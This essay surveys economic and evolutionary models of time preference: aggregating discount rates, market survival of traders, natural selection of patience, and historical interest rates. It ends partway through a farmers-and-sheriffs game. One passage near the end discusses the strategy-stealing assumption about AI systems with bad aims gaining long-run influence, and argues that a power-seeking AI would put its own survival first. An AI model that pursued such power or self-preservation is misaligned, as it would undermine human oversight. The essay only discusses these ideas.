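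Geoffrey Heal and Antony Millner applied the idea to climate policy in *Agreeing to Disagree on Climate Policy* (2014). Economists who prefer different discount rates disagree widely about how much to spend now to prevent damage in later centuries. Heal and Millner regard the choice of rate as an ethical question on which reasonable people differ, so they combine the opinions instead of looking for the correct one. If the group does this efficiently, its discount rate declines to the lowest rate that any member holds. Even if people with a 5% rate started with 99% of the weight and people with a 1% rate had the rest, the two camps would have equal influence over benefits about 115 years away.

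But the group may not stick to its plan. Suppose it must choose between 100 units of utility in year 100 and 102 units in year 101. Today, its discount rate between those two years is about 1.1%, so it prefers to wait for the 102. If the members average their discount factors again when year 100 arrives, the rate between that year and the next is about 3%, and they take the 100. The group reverses its choice as a hyperbolic discounter would, even though each member discounts exponentially and has kept the same preferences.

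The group can avoid the reversal by fixing its original weights to calendar years. But by year 100 this gives the patient agent about 98% of the influence over the choice between that year and the next. The impatient agent agreed to this when the distant future hardly mattered to it, but in year 100 it would have good reason to renegotiate.

Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke, in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018), looked for a constant discount rate that a social planner could use instead. They required the planner to give some weight to every person in every generation, and to prefer one policy to another whenever all of those people do. They proved that, if the horizon is long enough, the planner must generally be more patient than the most patient individual. In a group with rates of 1% and 5%, the planner's rate would have to be below 1%.

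This happens because people in later generations don't discount their own time. Someone alive today who discounts at 1% a year gives a benefit in year 100 a weight of 0.37, while someone alive in year 100 gives it full weight. If the planner counts the later person's view a tenth as heavily as the first person's, the total weight on that benefit is 0.47, which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.76% a year.

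## Does patience still win when the future is uncertain?

Ramsey's families know what their capital will earn. If returns are uncertain, agents can disagree about them and bet against each other, and a patient agent with poor judgement might lose money faster than it saves.

### The market selection hypothesis

In the 1950s, economists such as Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman defended the assumption that firms maximise profits by arguing that competition removes the firms that don't. Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner later made a similar argument about investors: the best forecasters grow rich, and prices come to reflect their forecasts. Blume and Easley (2007) trace this history in *Market Competition and Selection*. They call the idea that markets shift resources towards rational decision-makers the market selection hypothesis, where "rational" usually includes having correct beliefs. Alchian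 pointed out that the fastest runner wins a race "even if all the competitors loaf", and that competition between firms likewise selects only among those that exist.

The hypothesis is about accuracy, but markets also reward saving. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) models both. A finite number of traders live forever, and in each period one of several states occurs, such as a coin landing heads or tails. Each trader has its own discount factor and a fixed belief about each state's probability. The total amount of goods stays between fixed limits, so the economy can't grow forever. Markets are complete, as in Bewley's economy. Here that means traders can also buy or sell a ticket for each state that pays one coin if that state occurs.

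Traders keep trading until nobody can gain from another trade. Then, for any sequence of states up to period t, each trader's consumption c satisfies

β^t × p × u′(c) = k × price

Here p is the probability that the trader gave to that sequence, and u′(c) is its marginal utility, the value to it of one more coin to spend. The constant k is smaller for richer traders, and the price is what everyone pays for a coin delivered after that sequence. Dividing trader 2's equation by trader 1's removes the price:

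u₂′(c₂) / u₁′(c₁) = (k₂/k₁) × (β₁/β₂)^t × (p₁/p₂)

The ratio rises over time if trader 1 is more patient, or if trader 1 gave a higher probability to what actually happened. Now take logarithms and divide by t. As t grows, the constant stops mattering, and by the law of large numbers the right-hand side approaches s₁ − s₂, the difference between the traders' survival indexes. A trader's index is

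s = log β − I

I = sum over states of π × log(π/q)

where π is a state's true probability and q is the trader's belief. I is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and positive otherwise.

If trader 1 has the higher index, the ratio of trader 2's marginal utility to trader 1's grows without limit. Trader 1's marginal utility can't fall to zero, because trader 1 can't consume more than the economy's limited total. So trader 2's marginal utility must grow without limit, which means its consumption tends to zero. Blume and Easley then say trader 2 *vanishes*. A trader *survives* if its consumption doesn't tend to zero, even if that consumption is tiny most of the time. Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index, so they don't affect who survives.

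If everyone's beliefs are correct, the index is just log β, and only the most patient traders survive. The others vanish even if they receive an income in every period, because they have sold that income in advance.

### Betting on a coin

Suppose the patient agent (1% a year) and the impatient agent (5%) bet once a year on a fair coin. With exponential weights, log β is −0.01 for the patient agent and −0.05 for the impatient one, so patience gives the first an advantage of 0.04. The impatient agent knows that the coin is fair. The patient agent believes that heads has probability 0.6 and never changes its mind. This error costs it

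0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.020

The penalty for the patient agent's error is smaller than its advantage from patience, so it survives and the better-informed agent vanishes. If the patient agent instead believed that heads had probability 0.65, the penalty would be 0.047, and the patient agent would vanish.

With logarithmic utility, each agent saves a share β of its wealth and bets those savings in proportion to its beliefs, so the patient agent puts 60% on heads and the impatient one 50%. Heads multiplies the ratio of the patient agent's wealth to the impatient agent's by e^0.04 × 0.6/0.5, or about 1.25, and tails multiplies it by about 0.83. After one head and one tail, the ratio is 4% higher.

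As the patient agent comes to own nearly everything, the market price of a bet on heads approaches the price that would be fair if heads had probability 0.6. The impatient agent knows that bets on tails are too cheap and usually profits from them, but it spends more than it gains.

| Patient agent's belief about heads | Yearly cost of the error | Who survives | Typical years until the survivor has 99% of the wealth, from an equal start |
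|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0 | Patient agent | 115 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | Patient agent | 235 |
| 0.639 | 0.040 | Both | Never settles |
| 0.65 | 0.047 | Impatient agent | 642 |

When the two indexes are equal, wealth swings between the agents forever, and each repeatedly holds almost all of it. Blume and Easley show that with more than two agents and at least four states, an agent can tie for the highest index and still vanish because its beliefs lie between those of the others.

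Luck can hide the trend for a long time. After a century, a patient agent with a belief of 0.6 has an 18% chance of being behind, and one with a belief of 0.65 has a 38% chance of being ahead. Averages can also mislead, because a few very lucky histories pull them up. The *expected* ratio of the patient agent's wealth to the impatient agent's grows by 4% a year whatever the patient agent believes, so even with a belief of 0.65 it reaches about 55 to 1 after a century. Blume and Easley make a related criticism of work from the early 1990s in which badly informed traders earn higher expected returns by taking more risk. Those traders can still vanish, because survival depends on how wealth grows in a typical history.

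The outcome in this example also depends on how often the agents bet, because the advantage of patience grows with each year while the loss from an inaccurate belief grows with each bet. With monthly tosses, the patient agent survives only if its belief is below about 0.541, and with 250 tosses a year it must be below about 0.509. In a market where agents trade on many independent events, a small difference in accuracy can therefore outweigh a large difference in patience.

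### Growing economies

If the economy grows, survival also depends on θ, the measure of how quickly extra consumption loses value. An agent with a high θ saves less if it expects to be richer later. Blume and Easley show that steady growth at a rate g changes the index, in effect, to

s = log β − I − θ × g

Economists usually call θ risk aversion, but Blume and Easley point out that it would matter here even if there were no risk.

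At 2% growth, raising θ by one lowers an agent's index as much as adding two percentage points to its discount rate. Suppose both agents have correct beliefs, and θ is 4 for the patient agent and 1 for the impatient one. Their indexes are −0.09 and −0.07, so the impatient agent, whose index is higher, takes over. The return on wealth settles at 7%, and by the Keynes–Ramsey rule the patient agent's consumption grows at (7% − 1%)/4, or 1.5% a year. Because the economy grows faster, the patient agent's share of total consumption halves about every 140 years, even though its own consumption doubles about every 46 years. If its θ were 2, the patient agent would take over instead.

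Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studies investors who disagree about how fast the economy will grow on average. His survival index combines patience, risk aversion and accuracy. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, gives a more general index that includes Yan's model as a special case. In that case, the cost of a wrong belief is

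I = ½ × (e/σ)²

where e is the error in the investor's growth forecast and σ is the yearly volatility of growth. If volatility is 3%, a forecast that is wrong by half a percentage point costs 0.014, and one that is wrong by a full point costs 0.056. If both agents have the same θ, the patient agent's advantage of 0.04 makes up for an error of at most about 0.85 points.

Muraviev also lets people care about how their consumption compares with a standard set by the whole economy's past consumption. For an agent whose θ is above 1, this lowers the effective θ, which is the value that matters for survival. If the patient agent with a θ of 4 cared about the standard with a strength of 0.8, its effective θ would be 1.6, and it would beat the impatient agent after all.

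Selection for accuracy can take centuries. *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs* (Majumdar, 2026) compares two equally patient investors, only one of whom has correct beliefs. It shows that the ratio of the accurate investor's consumption to the other's grows at a long-run rate of I/θ, where I depends on the size of the other's error and θ is risk aversion. With a half-point error and a θ of 1, the accurate investor typically needs about 330 years to go from half of total consumption to 99%. With a θ of 3, it takes about 990 years, because more cautious investors make smaller bets. A four-point difference in patience produces the same shift faster, in 115 years at a θ of 1 and 345 years at a θ of 3.

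Yan called selection for correct beliefs "excessively slow", based on his calibrations. He also found that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor dominate while holding beliefs that stay far from the truth.

All these results assume that θ stays the same as an agent gets richer. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) drops this assumption for investors who differ only in their beliefs. It finds that the more accurate investors still win if either total resources or θ has an upper limit. If neither does, investors can have very different marginal utilities but similar consumption, and the less accurate ones may survive.

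The same reasoning applies to patience. Suppose that for both agents, each extra coin of yearly consumption is worth about 10% less than the one before, however much they already consume. The patient agent's consumption then rises by about 0.4 coins a year more than the impatient agent's. If total consumption starts at 100 coins a year and grows by 2% a year, this lead eventually shrinks as a fraction of the total. The patient agent ends up consuming more, but each agent's share approaches one half.

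### Missing markets

Complete markets let an agent bet against any belief it thinks is wrong. If some of those bets aren't available, an agent can lose even though it is more patient and better informed.

Blume and Easley give an example with two equally patient traders who can save only by buying a single asset. The asset doubles their money every period. One trader knows this, but the other always expects it to triple. Both have a θ of 0.5, so they save more when they expect a higher return. The optimist saves 37.5% of its wealth each period, and the informed trader saves 25%. By the tenth period, the informed trader has less than 3% of their combined wealth. It would do better if it could sell the optimist tickets that paid only when the asset tripled.

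Greater patience might not rescue the informed trader. Both traders have a discount factor of about 0.35 per period, so a period is best thought of as a generation. If the informed trader's factor were 0.4 and returns stayed the same, it would save 32% of its wealth, still less than the optimist saves. If θ were above 1, traders who expected high returns would save less, so pessimism would help instead. Blume and Easley also describe an economy by Beker and Chattopadhyay, with only money and one risky asset, in which a patient trader with correct beliefs dies out.

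Unequal access to markets can have a similar effect. *Long-run survival in limited stock market participation models with power utilities* (Kwon and Larsen, 2025) compares two traders with equally accurate beliefs, one who can hold stocks and one who can only lend money. If they are equally patient, the lender's share of consumption tends to zero because she misses the higher average return on stocks. Both survive if she is more patient by the right amount.

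For example, suppose θ is 0.5, dividends grow by 2% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and the lender's discount rate is 4%. Both traders survive if the stockholder's rate is between 4.5% and 5%. If it is between 4% and 4.5%, the lender vanishes even though she is more patient.

Incomplete markets have no general survival index like the one for complete markets, so economists have to work out case by case who survives and how quickly. In the example with the optimist, survival depends on how much each trader saves, and patience is only one influence on saving.

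### Separate attitudes to risk and time

In the models so far, θ measures both how much an agent dislikes risk and how much it dislikes uneven consumption over time. Under recursive preferences, these can be two different numbers. In 2020, Jaroslav Borovička found that two equally patient agents with such preferences could both survive despite disagreeing about growth. As Majumdar recounts, the less accurate agent can dominate if the agents dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption. An optimist may hold more of its wealth in risky assets, which pay more on average, and may save more because it expects high returns.

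Borovička's agents all have the same discount rate, so his result doesn't directly show what happens when one is more patient. But it removes the guarantee that the agent with the better combination of patience and accuracy takes over. An agent that has lost most of its wealth trades at prices set by the wealthier agent, and those prices may let it recover. A small advantage in patience may therefore not be enough to eliminate a rival.

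### Agents that learn

Wrong beliefs are much less of a threat to a patient agent that learns, because its errors shrink, while an agent with a fixed wrong belief keeps making the same error. Suppose the patient agent starts by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After seeing h heads in n tosses, it bets as if the chance of heads were (h + 1)/(n + 2).

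After a century, having to learn the coin's odds has typically divided the patient agent's wealth by about 5, relative to that of an impatient agent that knew from the start that the coin was fair. Patience has multiplied this relative wealth by about 55 over the same period. The patient learner typically reaches 99% of the total wealth after about 160 years, compared with 115 if it had also known that the coin was fair.

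If two learners are equally patient, a small difference in how fast they learn can decide which one survives. Blume and Easley show that a Bayesian learner that has to estimate more unknown quantities learns more slowly and vanishes, even though its beliefs eventually become correct. But its losses from learning grow only with the logarithm of time, while the advantage of patience grows in proportion to time, so any lasting difference in patience outweighs those losses in the end.

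*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares Bayesians with no-regret learners, a type of algorithm from computer science. A no-regret learner doesn't need a list of hypotheses about how the world works. It adjusts its bets according to their results. Its regret is its total shortfall against the best fixed bet in hindsight, measured in the logarithm of wealth, and it counts as "no-regret" if its average regret shrinks to zero over time. Among equally patient agents, one survives only if its regret never exceeds any competitor's by more than a fixed amount.

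A Bayesian learner that starts with a finite list of hypotheses that includes the true one passes this test. It drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing, even if that regret grows only logarithmically. But if the truth isn't on the list, the Bayesian's regret grows in proportion to time, and it loses to every no-regret learner.

In one of Easley and colleagues' simulations, a state occurs 70% of the time, but the closest probability the Bayesian considers is 80%. The Bayesian had half of the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, but its rival had almost all of it in the second half of a million-round run. The Bayesian's error puts it at a disadvantage of about 0.028 per round. If it also had the patient agent's four-point advantage, it would have won with one round a year, despite never learning the true probability, but would have lost with one round a month.

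Overconfidence can also create an error that never goes away. In Muraviev's model, investors learn about growth partly from a public signal, and some misjudge how informative it is. In one example, the signal's true correlation with changes in growth is 0.5. An investor who ignores the signal outlasts an equally patient one who thinks the correlation is 0.9.

An agent that has to learn loses more wealth if the world changes. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time for a century and then 40% of the time for the next. The patient agent considers both biases possible but assumes that the coin never changes. By the end of the first century it is almost certain of 60%, and it needs most of the second century to abandon that belief. Compared with an impatient agent that knew about the change in advance, it gains a factor of about 3,000 in wealth over the two centuries through patience but typically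 loses a factor of about 3,300 through its errors, so it ends up slightly behind.

Easley and colleagues suggest a modified Bayesian rule that never lets the weight on any hypothesis get too close to zero. If changes are rare, the regret of an agent using this rule grows only with the logarithm of time. A patient agent that learned this way would eventually overtake an impatient one that knew every change in advance.

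## What discount rate does natural selection favour?

The savers and traders in the economic models live forever, so selection changes only how much each of them owns. Living things die and leave descendants. If children inherit their parents' level of patience, the level that spreads is the one that makes a family line grow fastest in the long run. Saving more doesn't always speed up that growth, because a lineage that keeps putting off having children can fall behind even if its members own more than their neighbours.

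### Discounting for death and for population growth

Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, illustrate this with a simple creature that reproduces without a mate. It breeds at age one and, if it survives, again at age two, and it divides a fixed stock of food I between the two occasions. Its offspring divide their food the same way. If it uses x units at age one, has u(x) offspring from them and reaches age two with probability p, its lineage eventually multiplies by a factor λ each period, where

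λ² = λ × u(x) + p × u(I − x)

The first term counts the young of one-year-olds and the second the young of two-year-olds. Robson and colleagues show that the division with the fastest growth is also the one that maximises

u(x) + (p/λ\*) × u(I − x)

where λ\* is the highest growth factor that any division can achieve. So selection favours a creature that gives its later offspring a weight of p/λ\*. Taking logarithms, the favoured discount rate is the mortality rate plus the population growth rate.

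For example, suppose the creature has one unit of food and a 50% chance of reaching age two, and x units of food produce 1.2 × √x offspring.

| Weight on offspring at age two | Food used at age one | Growth of the lineage per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 50% | 20.2% |
| 0.5 (discounts for death) | 80% | 28.3% |
| 0.39 (discounts for death and population growth) | 87% | 28.7% |
| 0 (ignores age two) | 100% | 20.0% |

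After a hundred periods, the fastest-growing lineage has roughly 1,000 members for every one in the lineage that doesn't discount.

Robson and colleagues call the sum of the death rate and the population growth rate the pure rate of time preference, but the two parts work differently. Discounting for death is a response to risk, so it raises a creature's effective discount rate but not its pure rate. Population growth matters because early offspring can start breeding while later ones are still unborn. A creature that counted only its own expected offspring would ignore this advantage, so selection would favour giving it either a positive pure rate or a desire for a large share of future generations.

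The same calculation works with yearly rates. If adults die at 2% a year and the population grows at 1%, a parent that delays a birth by ten years has an 82% chance of living that long, and the child is born into a population about 10% larger. To break even, the parent must expect about 1.35 later births, if it survives, for each one it gives up now.

A more dangerous world doesn't necessarily favour impatience. Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, point out that if the death rate rises equally at every age and birth rates don't change, population growth falls by the same amount. If the death rate rose from 2% to 4%, growth would fall from 1% to −1%, and the favoured rate would still be 3%. But a danger that affects only older individuals raises the rate. If the creature's chance of reaching age two fell from 50% to 25%, the favoured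 weight on its later offspring would fall from 0.39 to 0.20.

### Saving for later generations

In 1990, the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart asked how much selection would lead one generation to save for the next. They assumed that a lineage grows faster if its members consume more. As Collins (2013) explains in *Natural selection and saving*, selection then favours the "golden rule", the saving rate that gives a lineage the highest consumption per person it can sustain.

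Saving can exceed this level because a growing lineage must provide capital for its new members. Suppose it grows by 2% a year, and a member with k coins of capital produces 2√k coins a year. With 2,500 coins each, members produce 100 coins, set aside 50 for new members and consume 50. With 3,600 coins each, they produce 120 but must set aside 72, so they consume only 48. With 1,600 coins each, they also consume 48.

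At the best level of capital, extra capital earns 2% a year, the same as the population growth rate. A lineage stops saving at that level if its effective discount rate is 2%. A lineage with a lower rate would become richer but consume less, so it would grow more slowly and eventually be outnumbered. Among Ramsey's families, by contrast, the most patient one ends up with all the capital.

Hansson and Stuart estimate from population growth in several European countries since 1500 that the favoured rate is between zero and a few per cent a year. Collins notes that the upper end assumes preferences can evolve within a few centuries. If they can, faster population growth in recent times should have been making people less patient. Hansson and Stuart also suggest that harsh environments select for saving, and that this may be why regions with cold winters were the first to escape subsistence living.

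### A factor of two per generation

Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, derives a specific rate from the fact that a child shares only half of each parent's genes. He assumes that human time preferences have reached an equilibrium in which no mutation that changed them could spread. People should then be indifferent between options that pass on their genes equally well. His argument goes as follows:

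1. A mother can use a resource now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the proceeds when she is as old as her mother is today.
2. At that age, the two are equally well off and can expect the same number of further children, so a given amount helps each of them equally.
3. The daughter has only a one-in-two chance of carrying any particular gene of her mother's. To make up for this, the investment must double.
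4. If the population grows at a rate g over a generation of T years, each descendant becomes a smaller part of it. The investment must then grow by a further factor of e^(gT).
5. People lend and borrow until the interest rate i provides exactly this growth, so e^(iT) = 2e^(gT).

Taking logarithms gives

i = ln(2)/T + g

Rogers takes g to be about zero for most of human history. With a generation of 28.9 years, the figure for Taiwan in 1906, the interest rate is then 2.4% a year, which he considers close to actual long-run rates.

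The mother discounts at 2.4% because the benefit goes to someone who shares half her genes. When she receives the benefit herself, Rogers's formula gives a pure discount rate equal to past population growth, or about zero.

Her effective rate can still be high, especially when she is young. Rogers also considers an investor who doesn't know which family member will be there to benefit. In that case, a 20-year-old woman should discount improvements in survival at 5.9% a year over the next five years, but at only 0.7% a year between the ages of 35 and 40. An improvement that arrives when she is 40 is worth about 53% as much to her as one today. She discounts quickly at first because she can expect fewer future children as she ages. These results are much the same whether life expectancy is 20 years or 80, because a population with higher mortality must also have higher fertility to stay the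 same size, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, support the evolutionary approach but reject Rogers's interest rate. They object that mothers can make many such investments, and one interest rate can't balance them all. A 20-year-old mother's newborn daughter will reach her mother's present age in 20 years, and a 30-year-old's will in 30. An investment doubles in 20 years at an interest rate of about 3.5%, but in 30 years at only 2.3%. At 3%, the younger mother's investment would grow by a factor of 1.8, so she wouldn't invest. The older mother's would grow by a factor of 2.5, so she would want to invest more than the formula allows.

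In Robson and Szentes's example, mothers save for their daughters, but the daughters use the money when they are younger than their mothers were, so no mother makes the kind of investment Rogers describes. The rate at which mothers trade present against future resources then depends on relatedness, population growth and how much resources improve survival at each age.

Robson and Szentes also argue that Rogers measures the value of children wrongly, because he treats all newborns as alike when a child with a larger inheritance is more likely to survive and have children. In their example, parents who used his measure would save too little. They add that he ignores the chance that a daughter dies before she receives anything.

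Sharing only half of one's genes with a child introduces the factor of two that accounts for Rogers's whole discount rate, but it may also lower the effective rate. In a later model, Robson and colleagues find that this half-relatedness leads parents to devote more resources to their own survival and fewer to their children's. The parents are then more likely to survive, which gives them more reason to wait.

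### Disasters that strike everyone

These models predict more patience than many studies find. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that hunter-gatherers' yearly risk of death rises from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty. Population growth over the past two million years averaged close to zero, so the favoured rate, which is the sum of mortality and growth, should be about 1% to 4%. Some studies of living people find rates of 12% to 20%. These are effective rates, which lack of credit or distrust of the payer can raise, but Robson and Samuelson suggest that evolution may account for part of the difference, because the simple sum assumes that individuals face independent risks, while droughts, epidemics and hard winters threaten a whole population at once.

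Collins (2013), in *Impatience and aggregate risk*, gives an extreme example. Everyone has an even chance of having no children or two. If each person's luck is separate, a large population stays about the same size. If everyone has the same luck, the *expected* size is also constant, but the chance that anybody is left after ten generations is only 1 in 1,024. If anybody is left, the population is 1,024 times its original size. Selection only acts on populations that survive, and a surviving population has doubled every generation, so a lineage that had its children one generation late would be half as large as its rivals.

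In a milder case, suppose 2% of people die in an ordinary year and the population grows by 2%. About once every fifty years, a disaster kills a further 63% of people at every age, which is just enough to cancel the growth. In ordinary years, a lineage that delays its births falls behind by 4% a year, 2% because parents die and 2% because other lineages are growing. The disaster shrinks all lineages by the same proportion, so it doesn't help the lineage that waited. Selection therefore favours a discount rate of 4% a year.

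The simple sum gives a lower figure of 3.3%, because long-run growth is zero and the average chance of surviving a year is 96.8%, which corresponds to a mortality rate of 3.3%. An agent with a pure rate of zero that wanted to maximise its expected number of children would discount at this rate and be outcompeted by one that discounted at 4%. To compete, it would need either a pure rate of 0.7% or a concern for its share of the population.

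Disasters like this probably can't explain measured discount rates of 12% or more. With ordinary mortality of 2%, the population would have to grow by 10% a year between disasters, doubling every seven years, which is too fast for humans.

If disasters affect some ages more than others, the favoured rate can change with age. Robson and Samuelson give conditions under which it falls as people get older. Like the pattern Rogers found, this doesn't cause preference reversals, because the rate depends on a person's age and not on how far away a reward is.

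Robson and colleagues offer another reason why young adults may seem too impatient. If parents expect to have more to give their children later, extra resources will do less good then than they would now. Older parents, whose resources are shrinking, have reason to wait. This can change the rate at which people trade present resources for future ones, which is their effective rate, without changing their pure rate.

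### The long fall in interest rates

In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate* (2023), Stefanski and Trew look for the effects of selection in economic history. They use Paul Schmelzing's record of inflation-adjusted interest rates, which have fallen from 11–12% in the fourteenth century to 2–3% today. The record combines rates on the debt of whichever government was considered the safest borrower at the time, starting with the Italian city-states and ending with the United States. The return on English farmland also fell, from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1–2%.

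Stefanski and Trew propose that the population gradually became more patient because patient people had more children and passed on their patience, through genes or upbringing. They cite studies of Danish and Bangladeshi families in which parents and children have similar time preferences. There is less evidence that patient people have more children. It includes studies from Bangladesh and Indian villages, and a German survey of about 30,000 people that Stefanski and Trew (2020) describe in an earlier version of their paper. Germans who rated themselves as more patient on a scale from 0 to 10 tended to have more children, even after controlling for age, income and other factors.

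In the model, children are partly a way of providing for the future, so patient families raise more of them. Each 25-year generation multiplies a lineage's relative size in proportion to its discount factor. If two lineages of equal size had discount rates of 3% and 5% in 1300, the patient one would be 1.65 times as large as the other after one generation and about 1.2 million times as large by 2000. Selection this strong can transform a population within a few centuries, but only if families' discount rates don't change over that time.

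Stefanski and Trew set the spread of patience in their model for 2000 using Danish experiments and a worldwide survey, and the average using returns on shares. They then run the model backwards to estimate how patient people were in 1300. With these settings, the average discount factor corresponds to a discount rate of about 13% a year in 1300 and 6% in 2000. They don't use the historical fall in interest rates to choose the settings, so they can test the model against it.

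In the basic version of the model, interest rates fall by about nine percentage points between 1300 and 2000, compared with a trend decline of nearly eleven points in the data. Part of the model's fall comes from slowing economic growth, so Stefanski and Trew subtract the fall in a similar model where everyone is equally patient. They do the same for two extended versions, which add changes in productivity, population and life expectancy.

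| How the fall is measured | Fall in the data (percentage points) | Fall due to selection in the three versions |
|---|---|---|
| From 1325 to 2000 | 6.8 | 6.6 to 7.7 |
| Trend over the whole period | 10.9 | 6.4 to 7.3 |
| Highest rate minus lowest | 13.7 | 7.4 to 9.2 |

Selection explains roughly the whole fall by the first measure, but only between just over half and two-thirds of it by the others. In the published version, *Selection, patience, and the interest rate* (2024), Stefanski and Trew call selection alone the key to explaining the decline. That claim is stronger than the last two rows support.

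They reject several rival explanations for the fall in interest rates because the timing is wrong. Economic growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then sped up, which should have raised rates. Longer lives give people more reason to save, but life expectancy hardly changed before the nineteenth century and explains less than half a percentage point of the fall. Becoming richer might make people more patient, but most income growth also came too late.

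Safer lending is harder to rule out as an explanation. If lenders became less afraid of default or seizure, their effective discount rates would fall even if their pure rates stayed the same. Stefanski and Trew conclude that changes in risk can't explain the pattern, and Schmelzing says the debts in his main series never defaulted. But a lender in 1350 couldn't know that those debts would never default, and may have demanded a high rate because other borrowers had failed to pay.

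The model also relies on children inheriting their parents' patience exactly. Stefanski and Trew find that random differences between parents and children would speed up selection, because the few children who are more patient than their parents leave many descendants. Selection would be slower if the children of very patient parents tended to be closer to average, but there is little evidence on how strong this effect is. English wills from 1585 to 1638 show that richer fathers had more surviving children, as the model predicts, but this could be because the fathers' wealth helped their children survive, whether or not patience had made them rich.

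Even if the model is right, selection hasn't brought people close to a discount rate of zero. The average in 2000 is about 6% a year, and the model's most patient families, which would eventually take over, have a rate of about 2.2%. The advantage of patience may also vary by region. Stefanski and Trew describe work by Oded Galor and Ömer Özak, who found that people tend to be more oriented towards the long term in regions where crop yields were historically higher.

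### Funds that outlive people

Hanson's prediction that long views will eventually dominate applies to organisations as well as families. For centuries, interest rates have been higher than economic growth rates, so a fund that reinvested its returns could have owned a growing share of the economy. A fund that starts with a millionth of all wealth and earns 4% a year while the economy grows by 2% would own 1% of all wealth after about 460 years. A fund also doesn't have to divide its resources between itself and children who share half its genes, so Rogers's reason for discounting doesn't apply to it.

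Few funds have grown like this. Laws against patient philanthropy are one reason, and most charities spend much of what they receive each year. University endowments last longer, but they spend heavily too. An endowment that earns 5% a year and spends 4.9% loses share in an economy growing by 2%. It could spend at most 3% without losing share. Each new generation of trustees must also keep to the founder's plan. Hanson has suggested that genes may still control cultural evolution, even though culture changes much faster. That would help explain why long-term cultures haven't already taken over.

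Some critics reply that universities don't show that long-term strategies succeed. Universities may last because their status rankings rarely change, and their endowments don't grow very fast. Others think universities do hold back money, despite strong pressure to spend it, to have lasting influence. Critics also dispute the role of genes. Some expect cultural evolution to escape genetic control altogether, which would make Hanson's prediction more likely. Others say parents invest in their children mainly because they themselves will grow old, and would do so even if their children were exact copies of them. A fund doesn't age, so this objection changes the explanation for human impatience but not Hanson's prediction.

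A more serious difficulty is that the funds that grow fastest may not be the ones that spend least. Suppose many funds each earn 5% a year. Those that spend nothing face a 3% yearly risk of confiscation, while those that spend 1% on public causes face a risk of only 1%, because more people support them. On average, the total wealth of the non-spenders grows by about 2% a year, and that of the spenders by about 3%. Selection would then favour some spending now, even among funds that last for centuries. Selection can also favour impatience itself in contests where one side can take what the other produces, such as Levine and colleagues' game of farmers and sheriffs.

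## When does competition favour impatience?

Agents that wait often lose out under competition. Raiders may empty a full storehouse, and a rival may claim a field while a more cautious agent is still saving for a plough. But dangerous or hurried environments don't necessarily select for impatient agents, because a patient agent also has good reason to act today if doing so will leave it better placed in a century. An observer couldn't then tell it from an impatient agent.

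*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states a general form of this mimicry argument. If an AI with bad aims could use some strategy to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one and gain about as much influence. Christiano meant this as an assumption to use in other arguments, not as a proven result. Applied to discount rates, the idea is that a patient agent can copy anything an impatient one does, and will do so whenever that serves its long-run aims.

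A race for a lasting prize can penalise delay without penalising a low discount rate. Suppose a field across a river yields 5 coins a year for ever, and the first agent to cross will own it. A patient agent, with a discount rate of 1% a year, and an impatient agent, with a rate of 5%, set out at the same moment, and each can pay for a faster boat. If both can borrow, lend and sell land at a market return of 5%, the field is worth 100 coins to either of them, so they have equal reason to pay for speed. If they can't trade, and each maximises its total coins discounted at its own rate, the field is worth 500 coins to the patient agent and 100 to the impatient one, so the patient agent would pay more to get there first.

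People have had much the same argument online about competition between AI systems. Critics say that a system must first survive the short run, and that preparing for the long run can make that harder. Defenders reply that a system that seeks long-run power can account for this and will put survival first.

The reply assumes the patient agent knows what to copy. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, points out that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. A patient agent may also hesitate to act. *Should we expect the future to be good* suggests that altruists who care about the long term are less likely than short-sighted people to take radical action to influence it. But poor planning and moral scruples are separate from a low discount rate, so an impatient agent can have them too.

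In a talk about the far future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that maximise growth and power for their own sake. An agent that cares about how people live along the way can match such a rival only by giving up some of what it wants. This limit on mimicry helps rivals that care even less about the present than the patient agent does, like the saver that never spends. It gives no advantage to an agent that wants to spend more now.

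Mimicry fails more seriously when others respond to what an agent prefers, whatever it does.

### Farmers and sheriffs

Levine and colleagues study a game with two populations. Farmers grow wheat, and sheriffs can make them hand some of it over. Everyone begins a round with one bushel. To put numbers on the game, suppose a farmer that sows k bushels harvests √k. When a farmer meets a sheriff, the round goes as follows:

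1. The sheriff, who can see how patient the farmer is, spends s bushels on the means of punishment and demands a payment.
2. The farmer sows some of its wheat, eats the rest and decides whether to agree to the payment.
3. One period later, the farmer harvests its crop plus 2 extra bushels that it owes to the sheriff's protection, and hands over what it agreed to pay.
4. One period after that, the sheriff punishes a farmer that paid less than the demand by destroying 2√s bushels.

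The punishment comes a period after the payment, so a farmer with a discount factor of δ will pay at most δ × 2√s to avoid it. A sheriff that doesn't discount chooses s to maximise this payment minus s. The table compares a farmer that doesn't discount with one that gives each period half the weight of the one before. Totals are undiscounted because evolution in the model selects for total wheat.

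| Bushels | Patient farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient farmer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sown | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Total if it meets no sheriff | 1.25 | 1.19 |
| Sheriff's spending on punishment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Sheriff's demand | 2 | 0.5 |
| Total if it meets a sheriff | 1.25 | 2.69 |

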